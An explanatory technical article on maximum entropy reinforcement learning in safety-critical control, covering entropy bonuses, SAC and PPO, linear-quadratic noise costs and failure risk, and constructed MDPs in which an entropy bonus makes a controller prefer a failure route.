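# Maximum entropy policies and deterministic or high-confidence policies in safety-critical control

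## Random and deterministic policies, and what an entropy bonus does

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program acts on a system, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives either an action or a probability distribution over actions for each situation. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same situation. A maximum entropy policy is trained with a bonus for keeping its choice of action spread out, so that the finished controller acts as randomly as the task allows.

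The entropy bonus often makes learning faster and steadier on simulated robots. Its value in safety-critical control, where one mistake can wreck a vehicle or injure a patient, is less settled. Researchers have found that it causes some controllers to fail and leads others to avoid danger.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical model of a control task is the Markov decision process. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) includes a task in which a wheeled vehicle has to follow a path at high speed. The state describes the vehicle at one moment, for example by its distance from the path, its heading and its speed. The action is a steering and braking command. The reward might be high on the path and fall with distance from it. Many times a second, the controller reads the state and issues an action, and the vehicle moves to a new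 state. The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities of the new state depend only on the current state and action.

Judging an action by the next reward alone would be short-sighted, since a steering command that looks fine now can leave the vehicle badly placed for the next bend. The objective is therefore a discounted sum of rewards, the return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. The plain value of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The plain value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

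An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions and a discounted return always has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state, as Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Randomising between actions gives a weighted average of their values, which cannot exceed the largest of them, so putting all the probability on the best action never lowers the value. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, action 1 leads from the start state to a good state with probability p, and action 2 leads there with probability 1 − p. If the policy picks action 1 with probability x, the chance of reaching the good state is xp + (1 − x)(1 − p), which is linear in x. The best x is therefore 0 or 1, except at p = ½, where every x does equally well.

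Under the theorem, a random policy can still be optimal if it chooses among actions that tie. The theorem also assumes that the controller observes the whole state and that expected return is the only objective. When those assumptions hold, randomness in a finished controller needs a justification other than expected return. Randomness also has a practical drawback, which Grand-Clément illustrates with medicine. If a treatment policy is random, somebody has to explain to the doctors why a random number generator was used in the decision.

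### Measuring randomness

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a policy with a finite list of actions, the entropy in a state is

H = −Σ π(a|s) ln π(a|s),

where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s and the sum runs over all actions. If n actions are equally likely, this comes to ln n. One certain action gives ln 1 = 0, two equally likely actions give 0.69, and ten give 2.30. No distribution over ten actions has a higher entropy than the even one.

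Steering angles and motor torques are continuous, and there an integral replaces the sum. Most learned controllers of this kind draw the action from a Gaussian, a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation σ. Its entropy is

H = ½ ln(2πeσ²),

which is the same as ln(4.13σ). The mean drops out, so the entropy depends only on the width of the curve. It is 1.42 at σ = 1, zero at σ = 0.242, and negative below that; at σ = 0.1 it is −0.88. Each halving of σ takes off another 0.69.

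Negative entropies matter in practice because zero entropy means different things for discrete and continuous actions. A policy over a finite list of actions has zero entropy only if it is deterministic, but a Gaussian policy has zero entropy when σ = 0.242. On a steering scale from −1 to 1, that policy is still quite random, with about a third of its commands landing more than 0.242 from the mean. A deterministic policy over continuous actions has an entropy of minus infinity. For continuous actions, entropy also depends on the units. Expressing the same steering distribution in degrees instead of radians adds about 4 to its entropy without changing the driving.

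### The maximum entropy objective

Maximum entropy reinforcement learning, or MaxEnt RL, adds this quantity to the reward at every step. Training maximises

J(π) = E Σ γᵗ ( rₜ + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ),

where E is the expected value, the sum runs over time steps t, and H(π(·|sₜ)) is the entropy of the policy in the state at time t. The weight α is the temperature. It works as an exchange rate: at α = 0.1, one extra unit of entropy is worth as much as 0.1 of reward. At α = 0 the ordinary objective comes back.

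The optimal policy for this objective has a neat form, which Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017) set out in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*. Let Q(s, a) now be the soft value of an action, meaning the expected future reward with the future entropy bonus included. The soft value of the state is

V(s) = α ln ∫ exp(Q(s, a)/α) da,

and the optimal policy is

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α).

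The probability of an action is therefore proportional to exp(Q/α). Every action has some probability of being chosen, and that probability shrinks exponentially as the action's Q falls further below the highest Q, whereas the ordinary theory puts all the probability on the action with the highest Q.

To see how much the temperature α matters, suppose a vehicle in some state has three possible commands, with soft values 1.0, 0.8 and 0, and hold those values fixed as α changes. Because the list of commands is finite, a sum replaces the integral.

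| Temperature α | Command worth 1.0 | Command worth 0.8 | Command worth 0 | Soft value of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.004% | 1.01 |
| 1 | 45.7% | 37.4% | 16.8% | 1.78 |
| 10 | 34.7% | 34.0% | 31.4% | 11.60 |

As α goes to zero, the soft value approaches the ordinary maximum, 1.0, and the policy approaches always choosing the best action. As α grows, the policy approaches an even choice among the actions. At α = 10, nearly all of the soft value of 11.60 is entropy bonus, and the commands contribute only about 0.6. In a problem with many steps, the soft values of the actions also depend on α, so the policy approaches an even choice in every state only if all states offer the same actions and no episode ends early.

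Rescaling the reward has the same effect as changing the temperature, and a badly chosen scale can spoil training. In *Soft Actor-Critic*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) varied the reward scale on a simulated four-legged robot. With small rewards, the policy became almost uniform and failed to exploit the reward. With large rewards, it learned quickly at first, but then became nearly deterministic and got stuck in a poor solution because it explored too little.

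### Two learning algorithms

The same paper introduced soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard MaxEnt algorithm. One neural network, the actor, outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian over actions. Other networks, the critics, learn soft values from stored past experience, and SAC uses the lower of two estimates because a single estimate tends to be too high. Each update moves the actor's Gaussian closer to the distribution proportional to exp(Q/α). The match is approximate, since a Gaussian has one peak and exp(Q/α) can have several. The original version kept the temperature α fixed, and *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) added automatic adjustment.

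*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO runs the current random policy to collect a batch of experience, estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than the policy's average, and raises or lowers that action's probability accordingly. To keep one batch from changing the policy too much, it clips the ratio of new to old probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, which removes any gain from going further. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit.

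PPO can also include an entropy bonus, but it is optional, and Schulman and colleagues left it out of their comparisons on continuous control. The bonus rewards the policy for choosing actions more randomly in the states of the current batch, but PPO still estimates how good an action was from rewards alone. In SAC, the policy's randomness in the states an action leads to also adds to that action's estimated value.

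Both algorithms act randomly while they learn because the learner finds out what an action does only by taking it. A vehicle that always starts its turn slightly late never learns what happens when it turns earlier. Haarnoja and colleagues ran SAC and a deterministic variant five times each on a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions. SAC gave similar results from run to run, while the variant's results varied widely. The variant dropped both the random policy and the entropy term and explored with noise of a fixed size, so the test can't separate the effects of the two. It is still good evidence that randomness steadies training, though whether the finished controller should stay random is a separate question.

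### Noise in the actions and bias in the objective

An entropy bonus can do harm in two ways that are often confused. The first is execution noise, the randomness in the actions a controller carries out. A vehicle whose steering command jitters around a good mean will wander and may leave the road. *Mind Your Entropy* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that two simulated walking robots tended to fall over when their actions were too random, and it uses a smaller entropy allowance for them than for most of its other test tasks. After training, an engineer can remove execution noise more simply by running the mode policy, the deterministic policy that always takes the random policy's most likely action. For a Gaussian policy, that action is the mean.

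Objective bias is the shift in what a policy learns to favour because training rewards entropy. The bias is in the learned values, so taking the policy's mean or mode does not remove it. Zhan and colleagues split the soft value of an action into the sum of rewards from the present step onwards and α times the sum of entropy from the next step onwards. An action can therefore score well because it leads to good rewards, or because it leads to states where the policy can act randomly without losing much reward. Adding random noise to a policy trained in the ordinary way does not change its values like this.

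A made-up example shows the consequence. A vehicle reaches a fork and can take either a narrow bridge or an open yard. On the bridge, one of ten steering commands keeps the vehicle on the bridge and is worth 1.0, while the other nine are worth −10. In the yard, all ten commands are worth 0.8. Without an entropy bonus, the bridge is better, 1.0 against 0.8, provided that the controller steers correctly. With α = 0.1 and no discounting, the bridge's soft value is still 1.0, because the policy there puts practically all its probability on the one good command and so has almost no entropy. The yard's soft value is 0.8 + 0.1 × ln 10 = 1.03, so the optimal MaxEnt policy takes the yard 57% of the time.

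Taking the mode here lowers the average reward from 0.885 to 0.8, because the random policy sometimes crosses the bridge while the mode policy always takes the yard. The bridge, which earns more, becomes the more likely route only when the temperature is below 0.087.

Zhang and colleagues stress that this kind of bias remains after training has fully converged, so more data or longer training will not remove it. How often it does damage has to be tested empirically. In their tests of SAC on the four-legged robot, Haarnoja and colleagues found that taking the mean action, which removes the noise, generally earned more reward than following the random policy. They add that the mean action is not in general the best one for reward alone. An improvement when a controller's noise is switched off is therefore little evidence of how far the bonus had biased its choice of actions.

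The bias can also be useful. In the fork example, the yard is the forgiving option, and a designer might prefer the detour if a disturbance absent from training could knock the vehicle off the bridge. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) argue in *Viability of Future Actions* that entropy can protect a controller in roughly this way.

### Two meanings of confidence

People also call a policy "confident" in two largely unrelated senses. In one, the policy puts nearly all its probability on a narrow set of actions. The precise term is "low-entropy", which describes the shape of the distribution. A Gaussian with σ = 0.01 has an entropy of −3.19 whether its mean is the correct steering angle or one that would steer into a wall.

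In the other sense, the confidence is that of the people who approve the controller. They accept a high-confidence policy only after a statistical test has bounded the chance that it is worse, or less safe, than they require. Suppose a vehicle completes 300 independent test runs without a crash. If its true crash rate were 1% per run, this would happen only 4.9% of the time, so the engineers can reject a rate of 1% or more at the 95% level. That conclusion holds only if the test runs resemble future runs.

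Such a test concerns what happens when the controller runs, so a low-entropy policy can fail it badly and a random policy can pass. The spread of the controller's actions matters only through its effect on the outcome.

### What makes control safety-critical

In many tasks, a bad action loses a little reward and the controller tries again, but safety-critical tasks include failures that nobody can undo. Massiani and colleagues describe these failures with a failure set, the states that the system must never enter. A system can be outside the set and already unable to avoid entering it, like a vehicle heading for a wall too fast to stop. A viable action is one after which the controller can still avoid the failure set forever, and a safe policy takes only viable actions.

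Zhang and colleagues point out that in hard control problems, the viable actions at a critical state may be a tiny part of the whole range. This limits how random a safe policy can be, because its entropy in a state cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of viable actions there. If two steering commands out of ten are viable, the limit is ln 2 = 0.69, compared with ln 10 = 2.30 if all ten were viable. An algorithm that holds the policy to an entropy of 1 in that state forces it to take unsafe actions some of the time.

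Small probabilities also matter more the longer a controller runs. A policy proportional to exp(Q/α) gives every action with a finite value a nonzero probability. In the table above, the worst command at α = 0.1 has a probability of 0.004%, so a controller that met that state 20 times a second would issue the command about once every 21 minutes. Nobody will notice if the command is merely clumsy, but if it leads to the failure set, the controller is unusable for a machine that runs all day, and a test of a few minutes would probably miss the problem.

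Discounting makes long operation harder still. At γ = 0.99 and 20 decisions a second, a crash 50 seconds away has 0.004% of the weight of an immediate one in the return. Massiani and colleagues note that a large enough penalty on failure can make up for this. A discount factor closer to 1 can also do so. At γ = 0.999, the same crash has 37% of the weight of an immediate one. But Grand-Clément points out that the work most solution methods need grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 takes about ten times as much computation.

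## A linear system held near a set point: what random actions cost

Many controllers hold a machine at a set point, such as a height, speed or temperature, and push it back when it drifts. Near the set point, engineers usually treat the machine as linear, meaning that the next state is a fixed weighted sum of the current state and the command. They measure performance with a quadratic cost, which grows with the square of the error and the square of the effort. In these linear-quadratic problems, the effects of an entropy bonus have exact formulas. In the basic version, the bonus only adds noise to the commands, so the resulting increase in the quadratic cost is easy to calculate.

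### The optimal random controller

Let x be the deviation from the set point, u the command and x′ the next deviation, with x′ = Ax + Bu for fixed matrices A and B. Costs take the place of rewards here, so a MaxEnt controller minimises its cost minus ε times its entropy, where ε is the temperature. Ito and Kashima (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Optimal Density Control of Discrete-time Linear Systems and Schrödinger Bridges*, solve this for a controller that pays for its effort at every step and for its error at the end. The optimal policy is a Gaussian with

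mean −(I + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA x and covariance ε(I + BᵀPB)⁻¹.

I is the identity matrix. P comes from the ordinary problem without entropy, where ½xᵀPx is the lowest possible future cost from state x. The mean is the command the ordinary optimal controller would give, and the temperature appears only in the covariance. Zhu, Gao and Li (2026), in *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control*, prove the same result for a discounted problem that also penalizes the error at every step. They show that no other policy, Gaussian or not, does as well on the MaxEnt objective.

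With one state and one command, the derivation takes a few lines. It follows the route of Diaz, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Entropy Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control*: guess the form of the future cost, find the best policy under that guess, and check that the guess reproduces itself. Take x′ = x + u, with a cost of ½(x² + u²) per step and no discounting, and guess that the future cost from x is ½Px² plus a constant. Command u then costs ½u² now and ½P(x + u)² later, and completing the square gives

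½u² + ½P(x + u)² = ½(1 + P)(u + Px/(1 + P))² + ½Px²/(1 + P).

A MaxEnt policy gives each command a probability proportional to exp(−cost/ε). The exponential of a negative square is a Gaussian, here with mean −Px/(1 + P) and variance ε/(1 + P). The last term, which does not involve u, and the current step's ½x² must add up to the guessed ½Px², so P = 1 + P/(1 + P), or P² = P + 1, whose positive solution is P = 1.618. The gain P/(1 + P), the fraction of the deviation that the mean command cancels in one step, is 0.618, and the noise variance is 0.382ε. Without noise, a deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.382 after one step and 0.146 after two.

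The factor 1 + P is the curvature of the cost, or how sharply the cost rises as the command moves away from the best one. Greater curvature means less noise. The curvature is the same in every state, so the noise and its entropy are too. The entropy bonus is therefore a constant that cannot influence any choice, and the mean command does not change. In the earlier example of the bridge and the yard, the bonus drew the vehicle to the yard because the yard left more room for randomness. Here the only harm is execution noise, and executing the mean command removes all of it.

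Diaz and colleagues study systems in which random disturbances grow with the size of the command, as when a motor becomes less precise the harder it works. The controller's mean action still does not depend on the temperature in these systems. In the scalar example, a disturbance with a standard deviation of half the command makes the controller more cautious, lowering the gain from 0.618 to 0.554 and the noise variance from 0.382ε to 0.307ε.

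### The price of the noise

On average, random commands add half the curvature times the noise variance to the cost of each step. The curvature cancels, so the added cost is ½(1 + P) × ε/(1 + P) = ε/2. As a check, the noise gives the deviation a long-run variance of 0.447ε and the command a long-run variance of 0.553ε, and half their sum is also ε/2. With m commands instead of one, the added cost is mε/2 per step.

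Wang, Zariphopoulou and Zhou (2018), in *Exploration versus exploitation in reinforcement learning*, found the counterpart in continuous time. They define the exploration cost as the best achievable plain value minus the plain value that the MaxEnt policy earns. For linear-quadratic problems with one command, it equals λ/(2ρ), where λ is the temperature and ρ is the discount rate. This is λ/2 per unit of time, discounted and summed over an infinite horizon. At λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, the exploration cost is 1. Halving ρ doubles it, because later noisy operation then counts for more. Neither the dynamics nor the coefficients of the reward appear in the formula, so a designer can calculate the exploration cost without knowing them. Kim and Yang (2020), in *Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations for Maximum Entropy Optimal Control*, extend the result to m commands, where the exploration cost is m times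 as large, and to systems that are nonlinear in the state, provided that the command enters linearly and the penalty on effort is quadratic.

The formula does not distinguish between wasted effort and deviation from the set point. In Kim and Yang's model, the state responds only to the average of the random commands, so the noise variance does not affect its path and all of the extra cost is wasted effort. A real controller, however, issues commands at a finite rate, so each random command pushes the machine until the next one replaces it.

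Suppose the controller in the scalar example redraws its command ten times as often and each command acts for a tenth as long, so that x′ = x + 0.1u, while the cost and the entropy bonus per unit of time stay the same. The extra cost per unit of time is still ε/2, but the variance of the deviation falls from 0.447ε to 0.050ε because successive random pushes largely cancel. More generally, Szpruch, Treetanthiploet and Zhang (2022) prove in *Optimal scheduling of entropy regulariser for continuous-time linear-quadratic reinforcement learning* that the expected cost of a policy that redraws its noise on a time grid differs from the continuous-time ideal by at most a constant times the longest interval times the largest noise variance.

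### From cost to risk

Suppose the machine in the scalar example fails if the deviation exceeds 0.8 in either direction, and the controller's own noise is the only disturbance. The deviation settles into a Gaussian distribution with variance 0.447ε, which determines the long-run share of time it spends outside the limits.

| Temperature ε | Extra cost per step | Standard deviation of x | Share of time outside ±0.8 |
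|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deterministic, started at rest) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.150 | 0.000009% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.211 | 0.016% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.75% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.423 | 5.9% |

The extra cost rises in proportion to the temperature, but the risk of leaving the limits rises much faster. Between ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.4, the extra cost increases fourfold and the time spent outside the limits nearly 380-fold. Two controllers with the same exploration cost can also have very different risks, so an engineer cannot tell them apart by average cost alone. At ε = 0.4, the controller that redraws its command ten times as often is outside the limits 0.0000015% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the slower one.

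These figures assume that the noise is independent from step to step. Szpruch and colleagues show that independence is essential, because a controller that draws one random number and holds it for a whole episode does not, in general, have the expected cost that the theory assigns to the policy. Holding one draw can also be more dangerous. The scalar controller's deviation then settles at the draw divided by 0.618, with variance ε instead of 0.447ε. At ε = 0.1, about 1.1% of episodes end up outside the limits and stay there.

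The deterministic controller never leaves its limits only when there are no outside disturbances, and real machines do face them. In the model of Zhu and colleagues, the variance of the disturbances adds to the variance that the random commands cause. Suppose gusts of wind disturb the scalar system as much as the random controller's own noise does at ε = 0.1. The deterministic controller is then outside the limits 0.016% of the time. The random controller at ε = 0.1 faces twice the variance and is outside 0.75% of the time, about 48 times as much. A little noise can therefore cause more violations in a system that is already close to its limits.

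Ito and Kashima write that this added uncertainty "severely limits" the use of MaxEnt control in safety-critical systems. To address this, they keep the entropy bonus but require the state to have a chosen Gaussian distribution at a chosen time. In a one-step example that penalizes only control effort, the deviation starts with a variance of 1 and must have a variance of 0.25 one step later. Without an entropy bonus, the controller uses a gain of 0.5, and the average effort penalty is 0.125. With the bonus at ε = 0.4, the controller has to correct the deviation more strongly because its own noise adds variance, so the gain rises to 0.66 and the average penalty to 0.29.

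The constraint thus brings objective bias into a linear problem. If an engineer switches the noise off afterwards, the stronger gain remains, and the final variance is 0.115, well inside the requirement. The bias is cautious, but it increases the control effort. The constraint limits only the spread at the chosen time. A Gaussian has some probability beyond any limit, so the method cannot guarantee that the system stays out of a failure set.

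### Small hazards over many steps

If a controller has an independent chance p of failing at each step, its chance of failing at least once in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 10 commands a second, an hour has 36,000 steps. If p is one in a million, the chance of failure is 3.5% in an hour and 58% in a day. If p is one in ten thousand, the chance is 97% in an hour. For an hourly chance of one in a million, p would have to be below 3 in 100 billion.

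Testing such a controller is slow. To show with 95% confidence that its chance of failure is below one in a million per step, engineers need about 3 million steps without a failure, or 83 hours of operation at 10 steps per second.

At ε = 0.1, the scalar system spends only a small share of its time outside the limit. At 10 steps a second, that share amounts to between five and six steps an hour, and the chance of at least one exit in an hour is above 99%. Whether this matters depends on what lies beyond the limit. If an exit only sounds an alarm, half a second of it an hour is a nuisance, but if the limit is a wall, the first contact ends the run. Halving the temperature to ε = 0.05 reduces the hourly chance of an exit to about 0.3%.

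The formula for independent hazards works well here because the system loses 62% of its deviation at every step, and exits rarely occur on consecutive steps. In a system that responds more slowly, exits cluster. The same share of time outside then comes from fewer separate incidents, so the formula overstates the chance of at least one.

The risk is above zero at any positive temperature, but a low temperature can make it negligible. At ε = 0.01, the system spends less than 10⁻³² of the time outside the safe range. Someone who knows the linear system exactly has no reason to accept even this risk, because the noise brings no benefit. Noise may be worth adding when the system is unknown.

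### Noise that helps to learn the system

Kim and Yang tested MaxEnt control on linear systems without giving the controller the system matrices A and B. Their first system had 10 state variables and 10 commands. The controller ran its current gain with Gaussian noise added, collected enough measurements to solve for a better gain, and repeated this until the gain stopped changing. Each round needed at least 155 measurements, one for each unknown: 100 in the gain matrix and 55 in the symmetric future-cost matrix P. Kim and Yang added up the cost, without the entropy bonus, over the whole run, including the learning period.

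| Temperature | Measurements per round | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | 467.77 |
| 0.1 | 155 | 371.59 |
| 0.05 | 155 | 370.72 |
| 0.01 | 155.5 | 370.93 |
| 0.001 | 190.25 | 381.78 |
| 0.0004 | 548.5 | 458.22 |

Too much noise wastes effort, and too little makes the controller run a poor gain for longer while it collects informative data. The best temperature was 0.05, but the exact value mattered little, since the total costs at 0.005 and 0.1 differed by less than 0.4%. For a second system, with 20 state variables and 20 commands, the controller learned from one batch of data and did best at 0.1, with a total cost of 1,137.4. At 0.002 it needed 1,537 measurements instead of 610, and the total cost rose to 1,479.8.

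Kim and Yang also compared their method with an older one that explores by adding a sum of sine waves to the command. On the first system, the older method had a control cost of 496.48 and took almost twice as long to learn as the MaxEnt controller at a temperature of 1. They report only one amplitude for the sine waves, so this is weak evidence that Gaussian noise explores better. Both test systems were also stable and drifted slowly back to the set point when left alone. An unstable machine would need a stabilising gain before learning could start, and exploring on it would be riskier.

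As the model improves, the noise becomes less useful but adds just as much to the control cost, so the temperature should fall. Szpruch and colleagues work out how fast. Their controller runs a linear system in repeated episodes, updating its estimate of the unknown coefficients and computing a new Gaussian policy after each one. They measure its regret, the total extra cost compared with a controller that knew the coefficients from the start. If the temperature in episode m is proportional to ln(m + 1)/√m, the expected regret over N episodes grows no faster than √N ln N, so the average regret per episode tends to zero.

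The square root balances two sources of regret. In each episode, the noise adds regret proportional to the entropy weight, so a constant weight would make total regret grow in proportion to N. If the weight instead fell as fast as 1/m, the noise would add little regret, but the controller would gather information so slowly that errors in its model could dominate the total.

Szpruch and colleagues note that an earlier algorithm achieves regret of the same order with deterministic exploration, by alternating between a fixed exploration policy and the best policy for the current model. In systems where the optimal controller's own commands vary enough to reveal the coefficients, a controller that never explores on purpose does better still, and its regret grows only logarithmically. The theory for linear systems therefore supports exploration where it is needed, but does not show that exploration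 has to be random.

Regret also measures average cost without accounting for limits on the state. The schedule adds the most noise in the first few episodes, when the model is least reliable, and the noise takes about 1,260 episodes to fall to a quarter of its peak. In the scalar example, reducing ε from 0.4 to 0.1 cuts the time outside the limits from 5.9% to 0.016%. A machine that cannot withstand those early excursions needs a separate safeguard while it learns, or a simulator to learn in.

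### Where the linear results stop

A quadratic cost rises smoothly across the failure limit. In the scalar example, a deviation of 0.79 has almost the same cost as one of 0.81, although only the second is a failure. An engineer could add a large penalty for crossing the limit, but the cost would no longer be quadratic. Its curvature would differ from state to state, and so would the amount of randomness the policy can have, so the argument that the mean stays fixed would no longer hold.

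The linear formulas cannot show a benefit from entropy either. Ito and Kashima list robustness to disturbances among the advantages that researchers claim for MaxEnt control, but in the basic linear-quadratic problem the gain is the same at every temperature. Without its noise, the MaxEnt controller is identical to the ordinary one, so it handles a gust of wind or an error in the model no better. Any protective effect must come from features this problem lacks, such as a choice between a narrow route and one with more room for error.

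The analysis so far also omits limits on the command, which every real motor has. Suppose the scalar controller can only issue commands between −1 and 1, and the deviation is 2. The ordinary formula gives −1.24, so the best available command is −1. If the future cost keeps its old form, the MaxEnt policy at ε = 0.4 is the part of the Gaussian within the limits. Its average command is −0.76, about a quarter weaker than the full push needed in this state. The mode policy would restore the full push here, but using the mean would not. A complete solution would also recalculate the future cost, which can shift the mode as well where few commands work.

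## Quadrotor and vehicle control where few actions work

In the basic linear-quadratic problem, every state allows the same amount of randomness, so an entropy bonus cannot change which command the controller prefers. In many machines, that amount varies by state. When a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, starts to tip over, only a narrow range of rotor speeds will save it. Once it is falling out of control, all rotor speeds are about equally bad, so a MaxEnt controller can earn a large entropy bonus by choosing among them at random. Zhang and colleagues show that this bonus can make failure the preferred outcome. They prove it for specially built problems and present evidence that it also happens on simulated vehicles and aircraft, though SAC's poor results there may have other causes.

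### A toy problem with one narrow window

The toy problem has two decisions, each a number between −1 and 1. In the start state, a negative command leads to a good state and any other command leads to a bad one. In the good state, a command between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1, and any other command gives −20. In the bad state, every command gives −1. The discount factor is 0.99. Without an entropy bonus, the controller picks a negative command, then a command near zero, and receives a reward of 1.

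Now set the temperature to α = 1. In the good state, the controller has to keep practically all its probability inside a window 0.2 wide, where the most random policy has an entropy of ln 0.2 = −1.61. In the bad state, it can spread its choice over the whole range, which is 2 wide, for an entropy of ln 2 = 0.69. Seen from the start state, the soft values are

good state: 0.99 × (1 + ln 0.2) = −0.603

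bad state: 0.99 × (−1 + ln 2) = −0.304

The bad state has the higher soft value, so the optimal MaxEnt policy goes there 57% of the time. Its average final reward is −0.15, compared with 1 for the ordinary optimal policy.

Almost all of this loss comes from the choice of route one step before the window, as in the example of the bridge and the yard. Execution noise causes almost none of it, since in the good state the MaxEnt policy misses the window about 7 times in a billion. Switching off the noise makes the result worse, because the mode policy always takes the bad route and ends with −1.

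When Zhang and colleagues trained SAC on this problem, the mean of its Gaussian policy settled in the middle of the bad half, and almost all of its runs ended in the bad state. PPO settled in the good half. The Gaussian makes SAC more likely to choose the bad state, because its tails often hit the −20 outcomes unless it is much narrower than the window. In the good state, SAC learned a standard deviation of only 0.027. For the learned Gaussians, Zhang and colleagues calculate soft values of −1.696 for the good state and −0.485 for the bad one, so the gap grows from 0.30 to 1.21.

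### When entropy reverses a preference

Suppose two routes have returns R_good and R_bad, and the controller can act with entropies H_good and H_bad along them. A MaxEnt controller prefers the bad route when

α (H_bad − H_good) > R_good − R_bad.

If all the usable commands in a state are equally good and the rest are bad enough to rule out, the entropy is the logarithm of the width w of the usable range. The condition becomes

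α > (R_good − R_bad) / ln(w_bad / w_good).

In the toy problem, the return gap is 2 and the widths differ by a factor of ten, so the order flips at α = 2/ln 10 ≈ 0.87. The units of the command cancel in the ratio of widths. The discount factor also cancels, because both rewards arrive after the same number of steps.

| Temperature α | Soft value of good state | Soft value of bad state | Chance of choosing the bad state |
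|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.671 | −0.853 | 0.05% |
| 0.5 | 0.193 | −0.647 | 16% |
| 0.87 | −0.394 | −0.394 | 50% |
| 1 | −0.603 | −0.304 | 57% |
| 2 | −2.196 | 0.382 | 78% |

The random policy changes gradually with the temperature α, and at α = 0.5 it still takes the bad route about one time in six. The mode policy switches abruptly at α = 0.87.

Lowering the temperature α limits how much return the controller will give up, but it can still prefer a bad state. A range of workable actions ten times as wide is worth α ln 10 of return, which is 2.3 at α = 1 and 0.46 at α = 0.2. With that difference in width and α = 0.2, the policy would prefer a bad state worth 0.6 to a good state worth 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that at any positive temperature, the bad state's reward can be set below the good state's and the MaxEnt policy will still prefer the bad state.

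At α = 0.2, the temperature Zhang and colleagues used in their robot experiments, the original toy problem is harmless. Real machines, however, have several commands and take many steps, and the entropies add up. Suppose the good route leaves a fraction f of each command's range usable, for d commands over n steps, while the bad route leaves the whole range free. Without discounting, the preference reverses when

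α n d ln(1/f) > R_good − R_bad.

With α = 0.2 and a return gap of 2, a single command on a single step reverses the preference only if less than 0.005% of its range is usable. The threshold rises to 8% of each range with four commands, such as the speeds of four rotors, and to 61% with four commands over five steps. The preference can therefore reverse even if no single step requires very precise commands.

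This calculation assumes that the total return gap stays at 2 however long the bad route lasts. If every extra step on the bad route also loses reward, both sides of the inequality grow, and the outcome depends on the reward lost and the entropy gained per step. Long stretches where a MaxEnt controller can act freely without losing reward are therefore more dangerous to it than long stretches of failure that lose reward at every step. Massiani and colleagues find that failures can even repel an entropy-seeking policy if they end the controller's freedom to act.

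### Building a trap into any task

Zhang and colleagues generalise the toy problem with a construction they call the entropic bifurcation extension. It takes any Markov decision process with continuous actions and alters what happens after one chosen state s:

1. For each state s′ that can follow s, add a new state in between, here called a gate.
2. Redirect the transitions, so that s leads to the gate with the probability with which it used to lead to s′.
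3. Give the gate its own range of commands and split it into two intervals. Any command in the first leads on to s′, and any command in the second ends the episode.
4. Choose the widths of the two intervals and the reward for ending the episode so that the gate has the desired soft value.

For example, suppose α = 1 and there is no discounting. In state s, negative commands lead to X, worth 3, and positive commands lead to Y, worth 0. The MaxEnt policy then chooses X 95% of the time. For it to choose Y 95% of the time instead, the gate before X must have a soft value of 0 and the gate before Y a soft value of 3.

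The gate before X can have a passing interval only e⁻³ ≈ 0.05 wide and a penalty of 20 for missing it, which makes its soft value 3 + ln 0.05, or about 0. The gate before Y can have a passing interval 1 wide and an exit interval 24 wide with an exit reward of −0.23, which makes its soft value ln(1 + 24e^(−0.23)), or about 3. An ordinary controller can still pass through either gate, so X is still worth 3 and Y 0, and it still chooses X, while the MaxEnt policy now chooses Y 95% of the time.

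The two soft values have simply changed places, so the soft value of s is the same as before and the policy in earlier states does not change. The general proof works in the same way. To make the MaxEnt policy at s equal to a chosen distribution π, Zhang and colleagues give each action the soft value

Q(s, a) = α ln π(a|s) + V(s),

with V(s) at its old level, and then use the gates to produce those values. With discounting, a small reward for passing through a gate makes up for the extra step.

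Their theorem states that the MaxEnt-optimal policy at s can follow any distribution over the actions, while the policy in all other original states stays the same. Since the construction affects only one state, they can repeat it for every state. As a corollary, every task has an extended version in which the MaxEnt-optimal policy earns as little as the worst policy of the original task, while the true optimum earns as much as before.

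The theorem describes the exact optimum of the MaxEnt objective, so it does not depend on scarce data, poor exploration or neural network errors. Zhang and colleagues construct the traps deliberately, so the theorem does not show how common they are. The traps also become much harder to build as the temperature α falls. Making a gate look better than it is by Δ, without changing the ordinary optimum, requires a range of commands more than e^(Δ/α) wide. Making it look worse by Δ requires a passing interval narrower than e^(−Δ/α). The swap in the example needs a range about 20 wide at α = 1 and about 3.3 million wide at α = 0.2. A physical machine could reach such a ratio only by spreading the narrow choices over several commands and many steps.

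The theorem that the policy can follow any distribution also requires different commands to have different consequences, a condition its statement leaves out. If two commands lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, they lead to the same gates, and no choice of gate values can give one a higher probability than the other. Steering angles and rotor speeds usually meet this condition.

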